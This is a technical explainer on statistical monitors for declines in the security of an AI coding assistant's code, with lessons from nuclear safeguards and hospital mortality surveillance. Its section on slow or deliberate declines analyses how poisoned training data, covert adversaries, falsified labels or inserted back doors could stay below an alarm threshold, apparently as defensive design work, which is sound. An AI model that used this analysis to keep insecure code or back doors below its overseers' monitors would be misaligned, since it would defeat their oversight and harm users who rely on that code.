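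The audit was designed to compare two fixed models, so it is less suited to open-ended monitoring. If a provider changes the assistant after 10,000 uneventful prompts, the audit's betting score may already have fallen so low that it takes a long time to recover. CUSUM and e-detectors avoid this by restarting or adding new bets. The auditor also needs access to the original model or a large store of its answers.

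Some providers also return the probabilities that a model gave to possible next tokens. By comparing these for the same prompt from day to day, an auditor can detect a small change with fewer requests than by comparing sampled answers, which show only the tokens the model picked. But Kübler and colleagues point out that the same model can give different responses depending on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. The auditor therefore has to measure this ordinary variation first. A change in probabilities also doesn't show whether the code became less secure, so it is best used as a signal to run the security probes.

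### Adjusting live traffic for risk

A monitor of live traffic covers the work that people actually do, including tasks that nobody thought to test. Its main difficulty is that this work changes. Suppose an assistant writes insecure code in 1% of Python requests and 11% of C requests. If a tenth of requests are for C, the overall rate is 2%. Then a customer starts a large C project, and the share of C requests rises to 30%:

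$$0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 11\% = 4\%$$

The CUSUM in the running example would raise an alarm after about 690 outputs, although the assistant is as secure as before in both languages.

Surgeons have a similar problem, because a surgeon who accepts sicker patients will lose more of them without operating any worse. In 2000, the statistician Stefan Steiner and colleagues introduced a risk-adjusted CUSUM for heart surgery, in which every patient has an individual expected risk. Applied to an assistant, it gives each request $t$ an expected rate $p_t$ and looks for an increase in the odds by a factor $R$:

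$$w_t = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{R}{1 - p_t + R\,p_t} & \text{if the output is insecure} \\[2ex] -\ln(1 - p_t + R\,p_t) & \text{if it is secure} \end{cases}$$

The operator adds up these steps and resets the sum to zero whenever it falls below zero, as before. If every request has the same expected rate, this is the ordinary CUSUM. With $R = 2$, the two languages in the example give different steps.

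| Request | Expected rate | Step if insecure | Step if secure | Average step when nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1% | +0.683 | −0.010 | −0.003 |
| C | 11% | +0.589 | −0.104 | −0.028 |

An insecure C output adds less to the sum than an insecure Python output because it is less surprising, and a secure C output subtracts ten times as much as a secure Python output. Outputs in either language lower the sum on average, so it still tends to fall when the share of C rises.

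The adjustment can also detect a decline in the security of the assistant's code that isn't visible in the raw rate. If C falls to 2% of requests, the overall rate drops to 1.2%. If the assistant's odds of writing insecure code then double in both languages, the overall rate is still only 2.3%. The ordinary CUSUM doesn't start to rise until the rate reaches 2.9%, but the risk-adjusted sum rises for both languages.

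The expected rates should depend only on facts that the assistant can't influence. If the operator adjusts for the language of the finished code, and a new version starts using C for tasks that the old one solved in Python, the adjustment will hide the resulting rise in insecure code. Adjusting for the language of the existing project is safer. The operator could also scan each project's existing code and include the results in the model of expected risk, since GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaws in Sun and colleagues' tasks far more often when similar code nearby was secure.

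A monitor that watches real traffic may also need to adjust for changes in who is using the assistant. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that sessions succeeded more often when the user had more expertise in the subject. The analysis measured success rather than security, but it suggests that a wave of new, less expert users can worsen an assistant's results even when the assistant hasn't changed.

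No model of expected risk stays accurate forever, so the operator should also monitor the mix of requests, using reasonably large batches. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* found that the population stability index, a common measure for comparing new data with a reference set, raised frequent false alarms on small batches and became much more stable above about 200 samples.

Live requests come without prepared security tests, so the operator depends on a scanner or a language-model judge. Glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* describes a compromise for a customer-service assistant, in which a language model judges every conversation and people review a few each week to correct the judge's errors. The example concerns hallucinations, but an operator could monitor insecure code in the same way. The reviewers would also notice if a new version of the assistant changed the judge's error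 rate, provided they reviewed enough of that version's outputs.

### Outputs from the same session

Risk adjustment doesn't solve the problem that outputs from one session resemble one another. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 if outputs in a session are no more alike than others and 1 if they are all the same. For sessions of $m$ outputs each, $n$ outputs contain about as much information about the rate as

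$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten outputs per session and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 outputs are worth only about 360.

A CUSUM that doesn't account for this correlation will raise many more false alarms, since one bad session can add several insecure outputs in a row. In the running example, the same correlation would cut the ARL from 100,000 outputs to roughly 3,000. At 1,000 outputs a day, that means a false alarm about every three days instead of every 100. To prevent this, the operator can count each session once and mark it insecure if any of its outputs is insecure. Or the operator can keep the individual outputs and set the threshold by replaying whole sessions from the reference period in random order, which preserves the clusters within them.

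Results can also change during a session, even when nothing is wrong with the deployment. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested whether detectors could catch a decline during a single long conversation, using tasks that did not involve code. In each of 100 turns, the model received an update, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and had to answer a question about the current stock, budget or schedule. Some conversations became harder at a planned point, while others stayed equally hard throughout to give the detectors a baseline.

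But accuracy also fell in the normal conversations, even when the questions stayed easy. All three models, which were small or fairly old, went from about 60% correct answers in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. For most settings of the detectors that tracked accuracy, no threshold kept false alarms to 5%. Detectors that tracked other signs of quality, such as whether the steps of an answer contradicted each other, caught at most 11% of the planned changes within 33 turns. These signs hardly worsened as accuracy fell, because a model that has the wrong stock count can still reason consistently from it.

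Şenol also replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state, which kept accuracy high. A CUSUM detector tuned on one model caught only six of 18 planned changes in a second model and one of 18 in a third. A single conversation contains too few answers for reliable detection. In simulations starting from 80% accuracy, reliable detection required a drop of about 50 percentage points with one conversation, 20 with six, and 10 with eighteen.

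A monitor of a coding assistant should combine many sessions and compare outputs from the same point in a session, for example the thirtieth output with the thirtieth outputs of earlier sessions. Otherwise, the measured rate of insecure code may rise just because users have started to work in longer sessions. However, if a worse version of the assistant needs more attempts to finish a task, it makes sessions longer, and this adjustment then hides part of the harm.

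### Old and new versions side by side

A provider knows when it releases a new model, system prompt or harness, so it doesn't have to search for the moment of change. In a staged rollout, it gives the new version to a random share of users, say 5%, while the others keep the old one. Both groups use the assistant over the same days, so a surge of C code raises the rate of insecure code in both. The provider can therefore compare the two rates without a model of expected risk or a baseline from the past.

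A provider that knows when the change would have happened also needs less evidence to detect it. CUSUM requires a threshold of 6.46 in the running example because it allows for a change at any output. A provider that tests only for a difference since the release can use a threshold of $\ln(1/0.05)$, or 3.0, and have at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting an equally secure version. If the new version doubles the rate of insecure code from 2% to 4%, this test requires about 400 outputs from the new version to detect the increase, while CUSUM requires about 700. With 1,000 outputs a day and one release a week, the two methods would raise false alarms about equally often.

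However, collecting those 400 outputs takes eight days if the new version handles 5% of 1,000 daily outputs. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found harnesses with up to 18 releases a week, so the next release would often come out before the test finished. Sending more traffic to the new version shortens the test but exposes more users to a version that may be worse. For a provider with millions of outputs a day, even 1% of the traffic is enough to detect a doubling within an hour.

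The provider should assign each user or project to one version, instead of assigning requests individually. Otherwise, one version may continue work that the other began and copy its mistakes. But a few unusual projects can then create a difference between the versions by chance, so the calculation has to account for the similarity of requests within each project, as it does for sessions.

For a more precise comparison, the provider can send each request to both versions and show the user only one answer. It can then apply McNemar's test to real requests. Running both versions doubles the computation, and an agent needs a separate copy of the project for each version. The comparison works best for the first request in a session, because users base their later requests on the answer they saw.

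A side-by-side comparison gives both versions the same tasks, but the scanner can still make different errors on each version's code. People should therefore also label a sample of outputs from both versions, without knowing which version produced them.

The comparison also misses any change that affects both groups equally. A server fault may raise the rate of insecure code in both the old and new versions, and a hidden flaw that activates on a certain date can do the same if both contain it. The provider needs a probe set or a risk-adjusted monitor to catch these changes. A company that uses the assistant can compare versions only while the provider still offers the old one.

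## Can a slow or deliberate decline stay below the alarm?

A provider that compares each new version of its assistant only with the previous one can approve a long series of small declines. If the rate of insecure code starts at 2% and each of ten releases raises it by a tenth of a percentage point, it reaches 3% without any single comparison looking alarming. The decline can be accidental or deliberate, for example if someone poisons the training data. A monitor that runs across all the releases can limit the damage, but its effectiveness depends mostly on its baseline.

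### The smallest rise a CUSUM accumulates

The CUSUM in the running example drifts upward only when more than about 2.9% of outputs are insecure. If the average step stays negative after a change, as it does in one simulation in *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024), detection takes a very long time.

A smaller lasting rise only makes chance clusters of insecure outputs more common, and eventually one of them pushes the sum over the threshold. The table shows the average wait for an alarm and how many insecure outputs beyond the normal 2% users receive during that wait.

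| Lasting rate | Outputs until the alarm | Extra insecure outputs by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% (no change) | 100,000 | 0 |
| 2.1% | 56,000 | 56 |
| 2.2% | 33,000 | 66 |
| 2.5% | 9,200 | 46 |
| 3.0% | 2,300 | 23 |
| 4.0% | 690 | 14 |

Small rises take longest to detect, and they also do more harm before the alarm than a doubling does.

Such an alarm is easy to dismiss. At 2.2%, the monitor raises alarms about three times as often as normal, but reviewers would have to label some 20,000 outputs to distinguish 2.2% from 2%. If they check a few hundred, find nothing unusual and reset the sum, the extra insecure outputs start to accumulate again, and their total then grows in proportion to time. The operator should therefore record alarms for which reviewers found no cause, because a rise in their frequency is itself evidence of a change. Butt's detector for dishonest traders goes further and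 never clears a flag once it is set.

### Baselines that absorb the decline

Many operators recalculate the baseline from recent data because models, users and scanners all change. Suppose the rate of insecure code rises by 0.1 percentage points a month for 20 months, from 2% to 4%, and the operator resets the baseline every month to the average of the previous three. That average lags the current rate by two months, so the rate is never more than 0.2 points above the baseline. A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling starts to climb only when the rate is about 45% above the baseline, and here it is never more than about 10% above.

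With 1,000 outputs a day, this monitor would raise about 13 alarms in the 20 months, compared with six if nothing had changed. They would be spread over the whole period, and each would look like a false alarm. If the operator had kept the baseline at 2%, alarms would come every nine days once the rate reached 2.5%, and every two or three days at 3%, which is too often to look like chance.

A fixed baseline also has a weakness, because the operator has to trust the period it came from. Butt estimates the normal share of positive ratings from an initial window, assuming that most traders are honest at the start.

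### The square-root limit

With a fixed and accurately known baseline, a small decline can't hide much harm for long. Suppose the rate rises from $p_0$ to $p_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small. With a perfect scanner, the earlier approximation for the information per output becomes

$$I \approx \frac{\delta^2}{2p_0(1-p_0)}$$

After $N$ outputs, the evidence averages $N$ times this amount. A CUSUM designed for exactly this rise raises an alarm when the evidence reaches the threshold $h$, so the rise typically goes unnoticed only while

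$$\frac{N\delta^2}{2p_0(1-p_0)} < h$$

The number of extra insecure outputs is $N\delta$. Solving for $\delta$ and multiplying by $N$ gives

$$\text{extra insecure outputs} < \sqrt{2\,p_0(1-p_0)\,h\,N}$$

With a baseline of 2%, a threshold of 6.46 and a million outputs, the assistant could write at most about 500 insecure outputs beyond the expected 20,000 without triggering the alarm. That would raise the rate to 2.05%.

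| Outputs | Normal number insecure | Extra that can go unnoticed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 160 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 500 | 2.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,600 | 0.8% |

The square root arises because chance variation grows more slowly than a steady excess. In a million outputs, the number of insecure ones varies by chance with a standard deviation of 140. In a hundred million, the standard deviation is only ten times as large, while a steady excess would be a hundred times as large and would soon stand out.

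The limit is approximate, because chance can bring the alarm forward or delay it. It also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. For a rise this small, a threshold of 6.46 gives about one false alarm per 100 million outputs. Halving the threshold would lower the limit to about 360 extra outputs, but would produce a false alarm every 6.5 million outputs.

An operator who also keeps a running count of insecure outputs can detect an uneven decline. A total of 20,500 in a million, 500 more than expected, is suspicious whether the excess arrived steadily or all in the last month.

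### What the limit assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the operator knows the baseline exactly. If the baseline comes from $M$ reference outputs, its own error adds to the uncertainty, and the limit becomes

$$\sqrt{2\,p_0(1-p_0)\,h\,N\left(1+\frac{N}{M}\right)}$$

| Reference outputs | Extra that can go unnoticed in a million outputs |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 9,200 |
| 78,000 | 1,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 710 |
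| Baseline known exactly | 500 |

When the monitoring period is much longer than the reference period, the limit grows almost in proportion to $N$ rather than $\sqrt{N}$. With a reference period of 3,000 outputs, the number of insecure outputs could rise by almost half without triggering the alarm.

The mix of requests also has to stay the same, or the operator has to adjust for changes in it very precisely. In the earlier example, the assistant wrote insecure code in 1% of Python requests and 11% of C requests. A rise in the share of C requests from 10% to 10.5% would alone produce 500 extra insecure outputs per million requests. A fall of the same size would hide 500 extra insecure outputs caused by a real decline in the assistant's code.

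The labels must not be falsified, and the scanner's error rates must stay constant. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the limit for a million outputs rises from 500 to about 1,200. If an update raised the specificity to 95.1%, it would remove 980 false flags, enough to conceal another 1,300 insecure outputs. Deliberately false data are worse. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) analyses a CUSUM that combines readings from several sensors, and proves that a simple attack through one compromised sensor makes the detection delay grow in proportion to the ARL instead of to its logarithm. Anyone who could gain from a decline, including the assistant, should therefore have no part in labelling the code.

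Finally, the detector has to suit the rise. The CUSUM designed for 4% would treat a rate of 2.05% as almost normal.

### When the size of the rise depends on the monitor

The law that detection delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL assumes a rise of fixed size, but an adversary could make the rise smaller when the monitor is more sensitive. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) studies this case for a continuous signal and a CUSUM that is always correctly designed for the change. It measures damage as the size of the change multiplied by the detection delay, and finds that the largest possible damage before the alarm grows with the square root of the ARL.

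*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extended the analysis to separate observations, including ones with only a few possible values, such as pass or fail. If the ARL multiplied by the information per output stays bounded as the ARL grows, the delay becomes comparable to the ARL, so the alarm is little better than a false one. If the damage is proportional to the rise, it again grows with the square root of the ARL.

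For a baseline of 2%, the formulas give a largest average damage of about 34 extra insecure outputs before the alarm with an ARL of 100,000, and about 340 with an ARL of 10 million. The CUSUM in the first table allows up to 66 at the lower ARL because it has only one design. These figures qualify the earlier advice that a busy operator can make false alarms rarer with little downside. Making them ten times rarer delays detection of a doubling in the insecure rate by only a few hundred outputs, but it roughly triples the number of extra insecure outputs from the most damaging small rise.

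### Rises that grow or come and go

Ramtin and colleagues assume that the rate changes once and stays at its new level. If it keeps climbing, the expected rate today depends on when the climb began, and so does the weight of each output as evidence. A CUSUM then can't summarise the past in one number. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) uses a window-limited CUSUM, which tries only recent starting points to keep the computation manageable. The window has to be long enough for a slow climb to show up.

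A chart can also fit a sloping line to the data. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring* presents a chart that does this without an advance guess about the slope. When the chart raises an alarm, it estimates when the drift began and how fast it is. It assumes measurements that follow a bell curve, so an operator would have to apply it to something like weekly rates of insecure code instead of single outputs.

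An operator who can name the smallest rise worth catching has a simpler option, which is to design a CUSUM for the hardest permitted case. *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (2021) proves that, for a high ARL, this CUSUM keeps its guarantee even if the data go on changing after the change point. For insecure code, the hardest case is the highest acceptable baseline combined with the smallest rise worth catching. The guarantee holds however the rate varies above that level, but it doesn't cover the early part of a drift, when the rate is still below that level.

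Intermittent faults can also escape the alarm. If a server fault doubles the rate of insecure outputs for 300 outputs at a time, each episode adds about 2.4 to the sum on average, well short of the alarm threshold of 6.46. The sum then falls back to zero within about 400 normal outputs. The CUSUM in the example would detect fewer than one episode in ten. A hundred episodes would produce 600 extra insecure outputs, which a count over a million outputs would probably reveal.

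Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, argue that average delay is the wrong measure for some intermittent changes, because an alarm after the harm is done counts as a miss. They propose maximising the chance of an alarm within a set time, while limiting the chance of a false alarm in any stretch of a given length. Limiting that chance to 1% per 1,000 outputs guarantees an average of at least 99,000 outputs before a false alarm (the ARL), but a high ARL doesn't guarantee a low chance of a false alarm in every stretch. They compare the ordinary CUSUM, a window-limited version and a moving sum of recent evidence, which suit different degrees of knowledge about how long a change lasts.

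### Slow losses in nuclear accounting

People who guard nuclear material have worked for decades on detecting slow, deliberate losses. Plants that reprocess spent fuel regularly compare the plutonium that entered with what left and what remains. Because measurements are inexact, the balance is never exactly zero, so a thief could take a little at a time and the loss could pass for measurement error.

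*Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) shows how the timing of a loss affects the chance of detecting it. A yearly balance with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 3.3 standard deviations that falls within that year. If the same loss runs from July to the following June, each yearly balance contains only half of it, and the chance that at least one detects it falls to 75%. A CUSUM that gives a false alarm once every 20 years on average detects the spread-out loss 79% of the time, and a CUSUM combined with a yearly balance detects it 88% of the time. A moving 12-month total reaches 95%, but only because the simulated loss lasted exactly 12 months.

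CUSUM was much better than the yearly balance at catching sudden losses. When half of that amount disappeared in a single balance period, CUSUM raised an alarm 96% of the time, compared with 50% for the yearly balance. But Burr and colleagues cite a proof that a single test of the cumulative total is best against the worst possible pattern of loss within a fixed period. Testing more often doesn't help against that pattern and can make detection less likely.

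Nuclear accounting also shows that a large loss can go undetected when measurement errors don't average out. Burr and colleagues give the example of a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 0.3%, or 24 kg. By the rule of 3.3 standard deviations, a loss would have to reach about 80 kg to be detected reliably, ten times the 8 kg that international inspectors treat as significant. Part of the error comes from instruments that always read slightly high or low, and more measurements don't remove that part. A wrong baseline likewise gives a monitor of insecure code an error that more samples don't remove.

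### Defences and their costs

The direct way to keep a baseline from absorbing a slow decline is to freeze a reference sample of outputs and labels from a period that people have checked carefully. The sample becomes outdated if the model improves. If a better model lowers the rate of insecure code to 1.5%, the rate can rise by a third before it reaches a frozen baseline of 2%. The operator can deal with this by letting the baseline fall automatically but requiring people to approve any increase. This rule causes extra false alarms because some of the lower estimates will be due to chance.

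An absolute ceiling on the rate of insecure code, such as 3%, limits the decline even if every recalculation of the baseline is wrong. E-detectors suit this because their guarantee covers any rate up to a ceiling. But an assistant whose rate rose from 2% to just under 3% would write almost 10,000 extra insecure outputs per million without crossing the ceiling.

Running several CUSUMs with different designs can cover both large and small rises. *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems* (Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin, 2012) traces this idea in nuclear accounting to the 1980s, when B. Jones proposed running one CUSUM for abrupt losses and another for slow ones. The table gives average delays for a baseline of 2%. Each single design has an ARL of 100,000. The last column shows all three run together, with the same total number of false alarms as one design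 alone.

| Lasting rate | Designed for 4% | Designed for 2.5% | Designed for 2.2% | All three, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 33,000 | 19,000 | 17,000 | 26,000 |
| 2.5% | 9,200 | 5,300 | 5,800 | 7,000 |
| 4.0% | 690 | 960 | 1,300 | 830 |

The combination is never the fastest, but it is never far behind. An operator who wants only one CUSUM could choose the test that minimises the largest expected loss, as Mallik and Reeves (2009) do in *Sequential Methods to Detect Material Losses*. This criterion favours the design for 2.5% over the design for 4%. In its worst case, the 2.5% design allows about 43 extra insecure outputs before the alarm, compared with 66 for the 4% design, but after a doubling it allows 19 compared with 14.

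Long comparison windows protect best against a slow decline but take the longest to give a result. An assistant that produces 1,000 outputs a day needs almost three years to reach a million. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* describes the same conflict in nuclear safeguards, where no test can be both the most sensitive and the most timely. An operator therefore needs both a long window and a fast detector.

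Random human audits provide labels that don't depend on the scanner, and because the selection is random, nobody can arrange for the worst code to fall outside the sample. If people label 1% of a million outputs at ten minutes each, the work would take one person about a year. The square-root limit applies to those 10,000 outputs, so 50 extra insecure ones can go unnoticed, which corresponds to 5,000 in the whole million. Audits are therefore better for checking whether the scanner's errors have changed than for detecting small rises by themselves.

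New probes protect against an assistant that has learned the secure answers to old ones. The operator can write a large pool of probes, keep it secret and use each probe only once. New probes differ in difficulty, so the results vary more from week to week. The operator can remove most of this variation by also sending each probe to an archived version of the assistant, but this doubles the cost of running the probes and works only while the provider keeps that version available.

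### Harm that leaves the rate unchanged

All these defences rely on counting insecure outputs, so they can miss a small number of serious flaws. One hidden back door could do more damage than thousands of minor flaws, but if someone caused an assistant to insert ten of them in a million outputs, the rate of insecure outputs would rise only from 2% to 2.001%. Chance alone changes the number of insecure outputs by far more than ten.

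The rate can also stay the same while the flaws become more severe, for example if missing login checks replace weak error messages. Monitoring severity scores or each type of weakness separately can reveal this if there are enough cases. It won't reveal a flaw that the scanner doesn't recognise, or one that arises only when two pieces of code, each secure by itself, run together.

One confirmed case of a flaw that should never occur, such as a deliberate back door, is reason enough to investigate. To find such cases, human review and exploit tests have to continue for code where a single flaw could be disastrous, such as login checks and payment systems, even while the measured rate is steady.

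## What happened where such monitors have run for years?

Since 2007, a research unit at Imperial College London has run CUSUMs on deaths in English hospitals, and researchers have studied what happened after the alarms. Although this evidence comes from hospitals, it shows how alarms are handled when records are imperfect and busy people have to respond.

### The English hospital system

The system grew out of a public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. In 1999 the inquiry asked Imperial's researchers to analyse the results of operations there. They confirmed the concerns and showed that routine hospital records could help find poor care. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) describe the present system in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. It covers 122 groups of patients, defined by diagnosis or procedure,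 at about 135 hospital trusts (organisations that run one or more public hospitals). Each group at each trust has its own CUSUM chart, which makes about 16,500 charts, all adjusted for each patient's risk, like the risk-adjusted CUSUM for live traffic.

The designers worried that frequent false alarms would erode confidence in the system, so each chart's threshold allows only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. Across all 16,500 charts, that still means about one false alarm every three weeks. The strict threshold also makes detection slow. The charts that raised alarms between 2011 and 2013 covered an average of 46 admissions a month, with an expected death rate of about 4%. By the formulas given earlier, such a chart would need about 530 patients, or almost a year, to detect a doubling of the odds of death.

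Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. Staff at Imperial looked at each one and held back 206, for example because they had already written to the trust about the same group of patients in the previous nine months. For the other 654, they wrote to the trust's chief executive a median of 15 weeks after the CUSUM had crossed its threshold. Imperial also sent every alert to the regulator, now the Care Quality Commission. The regulator's analysts typically reported six weeks after the letter, and its cases stayed open for a median of 23 weeks.

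### Mid Staffordshire

The system's best-known alerts concerned Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust. Digital Health's *Data blindness* reports that Imperial's unit raised four between July 2007 and March 2008, and the Healthcare Commission, the regulator at the time, raised three. The trust blamed its records, and six witnesses from the trust later told a public inquiry that errors in recording clinical data would explain the high death rate, according to Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?*. The Commission agreed that the records had problems, but it counted 11 alerts before or during its investigation, which it called unprecedented.

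In March 2009, about 20 months after the first of these alerts, the Healthcare Commission (2009) reported deficiencies at "virtually every stage" of emergency care, including too few staff, inadequate nursing and missing equipment. Imperial College London says its alerts helped prompt the investigation. The alerts did not stop Mid Staffordshire's promotion to foundation trust status, which the Health Foundation notes came shortly before the investigation began, despite scrutiny by several public bodies.

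The CUSUMs at Stafford probably caught a long-standing problem rather than a sudden change. Digital Health also reports that a 2007 guide to hospitals had put the trust's deaths over three years at 25% above the expected number. The system could detect this because it compares each hospital with national figures instead of its own past. A monitor that took its baseline from Stafford's own records might have treated the high death rate as normal.

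### What investigators found

Cecil and colleagues went through the regulator's files on 204 alerts sent between 2011 and 2013. The regulator had asked for an investigation into 154 of them. The trusts usually responded by reviewing patients' notes, with a median of 24 patients per alert.

| Finding | Cases out of 154 |
|---|---|
| Care that the trust could improve | 106 (69%) |
| Failings in care that may have affected patients' outcomes | 38 (25%) |
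| Errors in how the trust had recorded diagnoses | 77 (50%) |
| Nothing to improve, or only an unusual mix of patients | 20 (13%) |

The categories overlap. In 55 cases, for instance, the trust found problems with both care and records.

The share of alerts that were real may be lower than 69%. Investigators who look through a hospital's notes will usually find something to improve, such as a delay in giving antibiotics, and these investigators knew that their hospital had triggered an alert. Cecil and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reviewers judged about 5% of hospital deaths potentially avoidable and found such deaths at every hospital they sampled. Without similar reviews at hospitals that had no alert, nobody can tell how much of the 69% is related to the alerts.

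Two other results from the files give reason for doubt. Trusts drew up action plans in 28 of the 48 cases in which they had found no problem with care, and 11 of those plans did not concern faulty records either. Trusts also reported problems with care in only 52% of the cases with repeated alerts, compared with 75% of the others, although repeated alerts should be more likely than single ones to point to a lasting problem. There were only 27 cases with repeated alerts, so the difference may be due to chance.

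An American trial, described in *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2022), is a more extreme example. It used control charts to look for rises in infections after operations. In a presentation of the trial, Baker and colleagues report that investigators reviewed 643 infections and found at least one departure from best practice in 638 (99%). But the list of best practices included some that surgical teams rarely followed. For example, they used a prevention checklist in only 30% of these cases. A review of patients without infections would probably have found departures almost as often.

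The same mistake is easy to make with code. If an alarm goes off and engineers read 24 recent outputs, they will very likely find something insecure or careless. They can learn little from that unless they know what they would have found in 24 outputs from a quiet week.

### Deaths before and after an alert

Another way to judge the system is by whether deaths fell after its alerts. Cecil and colleagues examined this for 172 alerts at 93 trusts. In the year before an alert, the ratio of actual to expected deaths rose by an average of 5% a month. According to their statistical model, the ratio was 61% lower nine months after the alert, by which time they expected a trust to have received the letter, investigated and made changes.

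The average monthly figures, which are for one group of patients at one trust, show when the fall happened.

| Period | Deaths per month | Expected deaths per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 months before the alert | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| 3–5 months before | 3.00 | 1.93 | 1.55 |
| Month of the alert and the two before it | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| 1–3 months after | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| 4–6 months after | 2.21 | 1.81 | 1.22 |
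| 10–12 months after | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.14 |

The ratio fell by 40%, from 1.89 to 1.14. The model's figure of 61% is probably higher because it compares deaths after nine months with the number expected if deaths had kept rising by 5% a month. More importantly, about two thirds of the excess disappeared in the first three months, before the letters arrived.

Some hospitals may have noticed the deaths themselves and acted early, as Cecil and colleagues learned on visits to a few of them. But a fall like this can also happen without any action. A CUSUM raises an alarm after an unusually bad stretch, which is partly bad luck. That luck usually doesn't last, so the following months look better, an effect called regression to the mean.

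The rise before the alerts can have the same cause. Suppose the CUSUM in the running example raises a false alarm while an assistant's true rate of insecure code stays at 2%. The final climb to the threshold takes roughly 600 outputs on average, and between 4% and 5% of these are insecure, because otherwise the sum would not have reached the threshold. Afterwards, the observed rate returns to 2%, so anyone who reviews the data later will see it double and then halve, although the assistant's true rate never changed. If engineers had rolled back a release on the day of the alarm, they would probably have concluded that the rollback worked.

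With 16,500 charts, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, chance alone would have produced up to 49 of the 255 hospital alerts in the period, or 19%. Cecil and colleagues think the true share could be higher, because the calculation assumes that every trust has the same underlying death rate. A trust whose rate is always a little above average needs less bad luck to cross the threshold. Even when a hospital had a real problem, bad luck may have helped set off the alert, in which case part of the later fall was due to chance. The study also left out repeat alerts during the follow-up, which are the most likely to come from problems that did not go away.

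For these reasons, the 61% doesn't measure the alerts' effect. The system may have saved many lives, but comparing deaths before and after its own alarms can't establish that.

### Trials with a control group

Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance affects both groups alike. In the American trial, 29 hospitals added control charts to their usual checks for infections, introducing them for one group of operations at a time, in random order. The charts led to 74 formal investigations, compared with 24 from the usual checks, and uncovered far more cases with several lapses in care. But the infection rate did not fall. It was 0.87 per 100 operations with the charts and 0.79 without them, a difference that chance could explain.

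A French trial had a better result. In *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts* (2020), Duclos, Chollet and colleagues assigned 20 surgical departments to use charts and 20 to carry on as usual, with 155,362 patients across the 40 departments. Major complications and deaths fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the departments with charts, or one fewer patient harmed for every 114 treated. The charts were simple p-charts, updated only every three months. However, each of these departments also appointed and trained two people to lead the work, put the charts up in the operating room, and held team meetings. The departments recorded an average of 20 changes to how they worked.

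The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the charts rather than the meetings and training. The departments that followed the programme most closely improved the most, but they may have been better at improving anyway. Still, what people do after an alarm may matter more than how soon it comes. The programme that worked used quarterly p-charts, which are slow to detect changes, while weekly charts with more sensitive limits made no measurable difference in the American trial.

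### Lessons from control-chart practice

Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, draw on long experience in factories and hospitals. They think researchers pay too much attention to the detector and too little to the work before and after it.

Before monitoring starts, the operator should check that the measurements are sound and then study past data to learn how the process normally varies. The operator should exclude bad stretches of data only after finding their cause, because excluding valid data biases the baseline. For example, the operator can exclude three days when a server fault is known to have affected the assistant, but excluding a week just because its rate looks high would set the baseline too low and lead to false alarms.

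Zwetsloot and colleagues also warn that a chart with an estimated baseline generally needs "impractically large" samples to perform as it would with the true one. Correlated data cause further misleading alarms. The usual remedy is to build a model that predicts each result from earlier ones and monitor the prediction errors. The operator should build the model on one part of the baseline data and set the limits on another, because a model fits the data it was built on better than new data, and limits based on the same data would be too tight.

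Some charts start after only a few observations and keep updating their baseline, which could suit software with several releases a week. However, their performance depends heavily on the early estimates, and a chart restarted at a bad release will take that release's rate of insecure code as its baseline.

The operator should write down how it will respond to an alarm before the first one occurs. In some factories an alarm stops the production line, while in others people only watch the process more closely. For a coding assistant, the plan could be to check whether the scanner has changed, run the probe set on the assistant's current and previous versions, and pause the rollout of any new release until the results are in. The plan should also name who can order a rollback.

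If a chart keeps raising alarms that nobody can explain, Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest that its baseline may be out of date. But a slow decline in the security of the assistant's code would produce the same pattern, so the operator should have people label a sample of recent outputs before accepting a higher baseline.

Despite decades of such advice, many organisations don't use control charts. Neuburger and colleagues cite a review of 1,488 charts used by 30 English hospital boards. Only 6% showed limits for how much the figures could vary by chance. One reason was uncertainty about which type of chart to choose. Zwetsloot and colleagues give a more general reason, quoting the quality expert W. Edwards Deming's view that nobody will implement a procedure that regularly needs an expert statistician.

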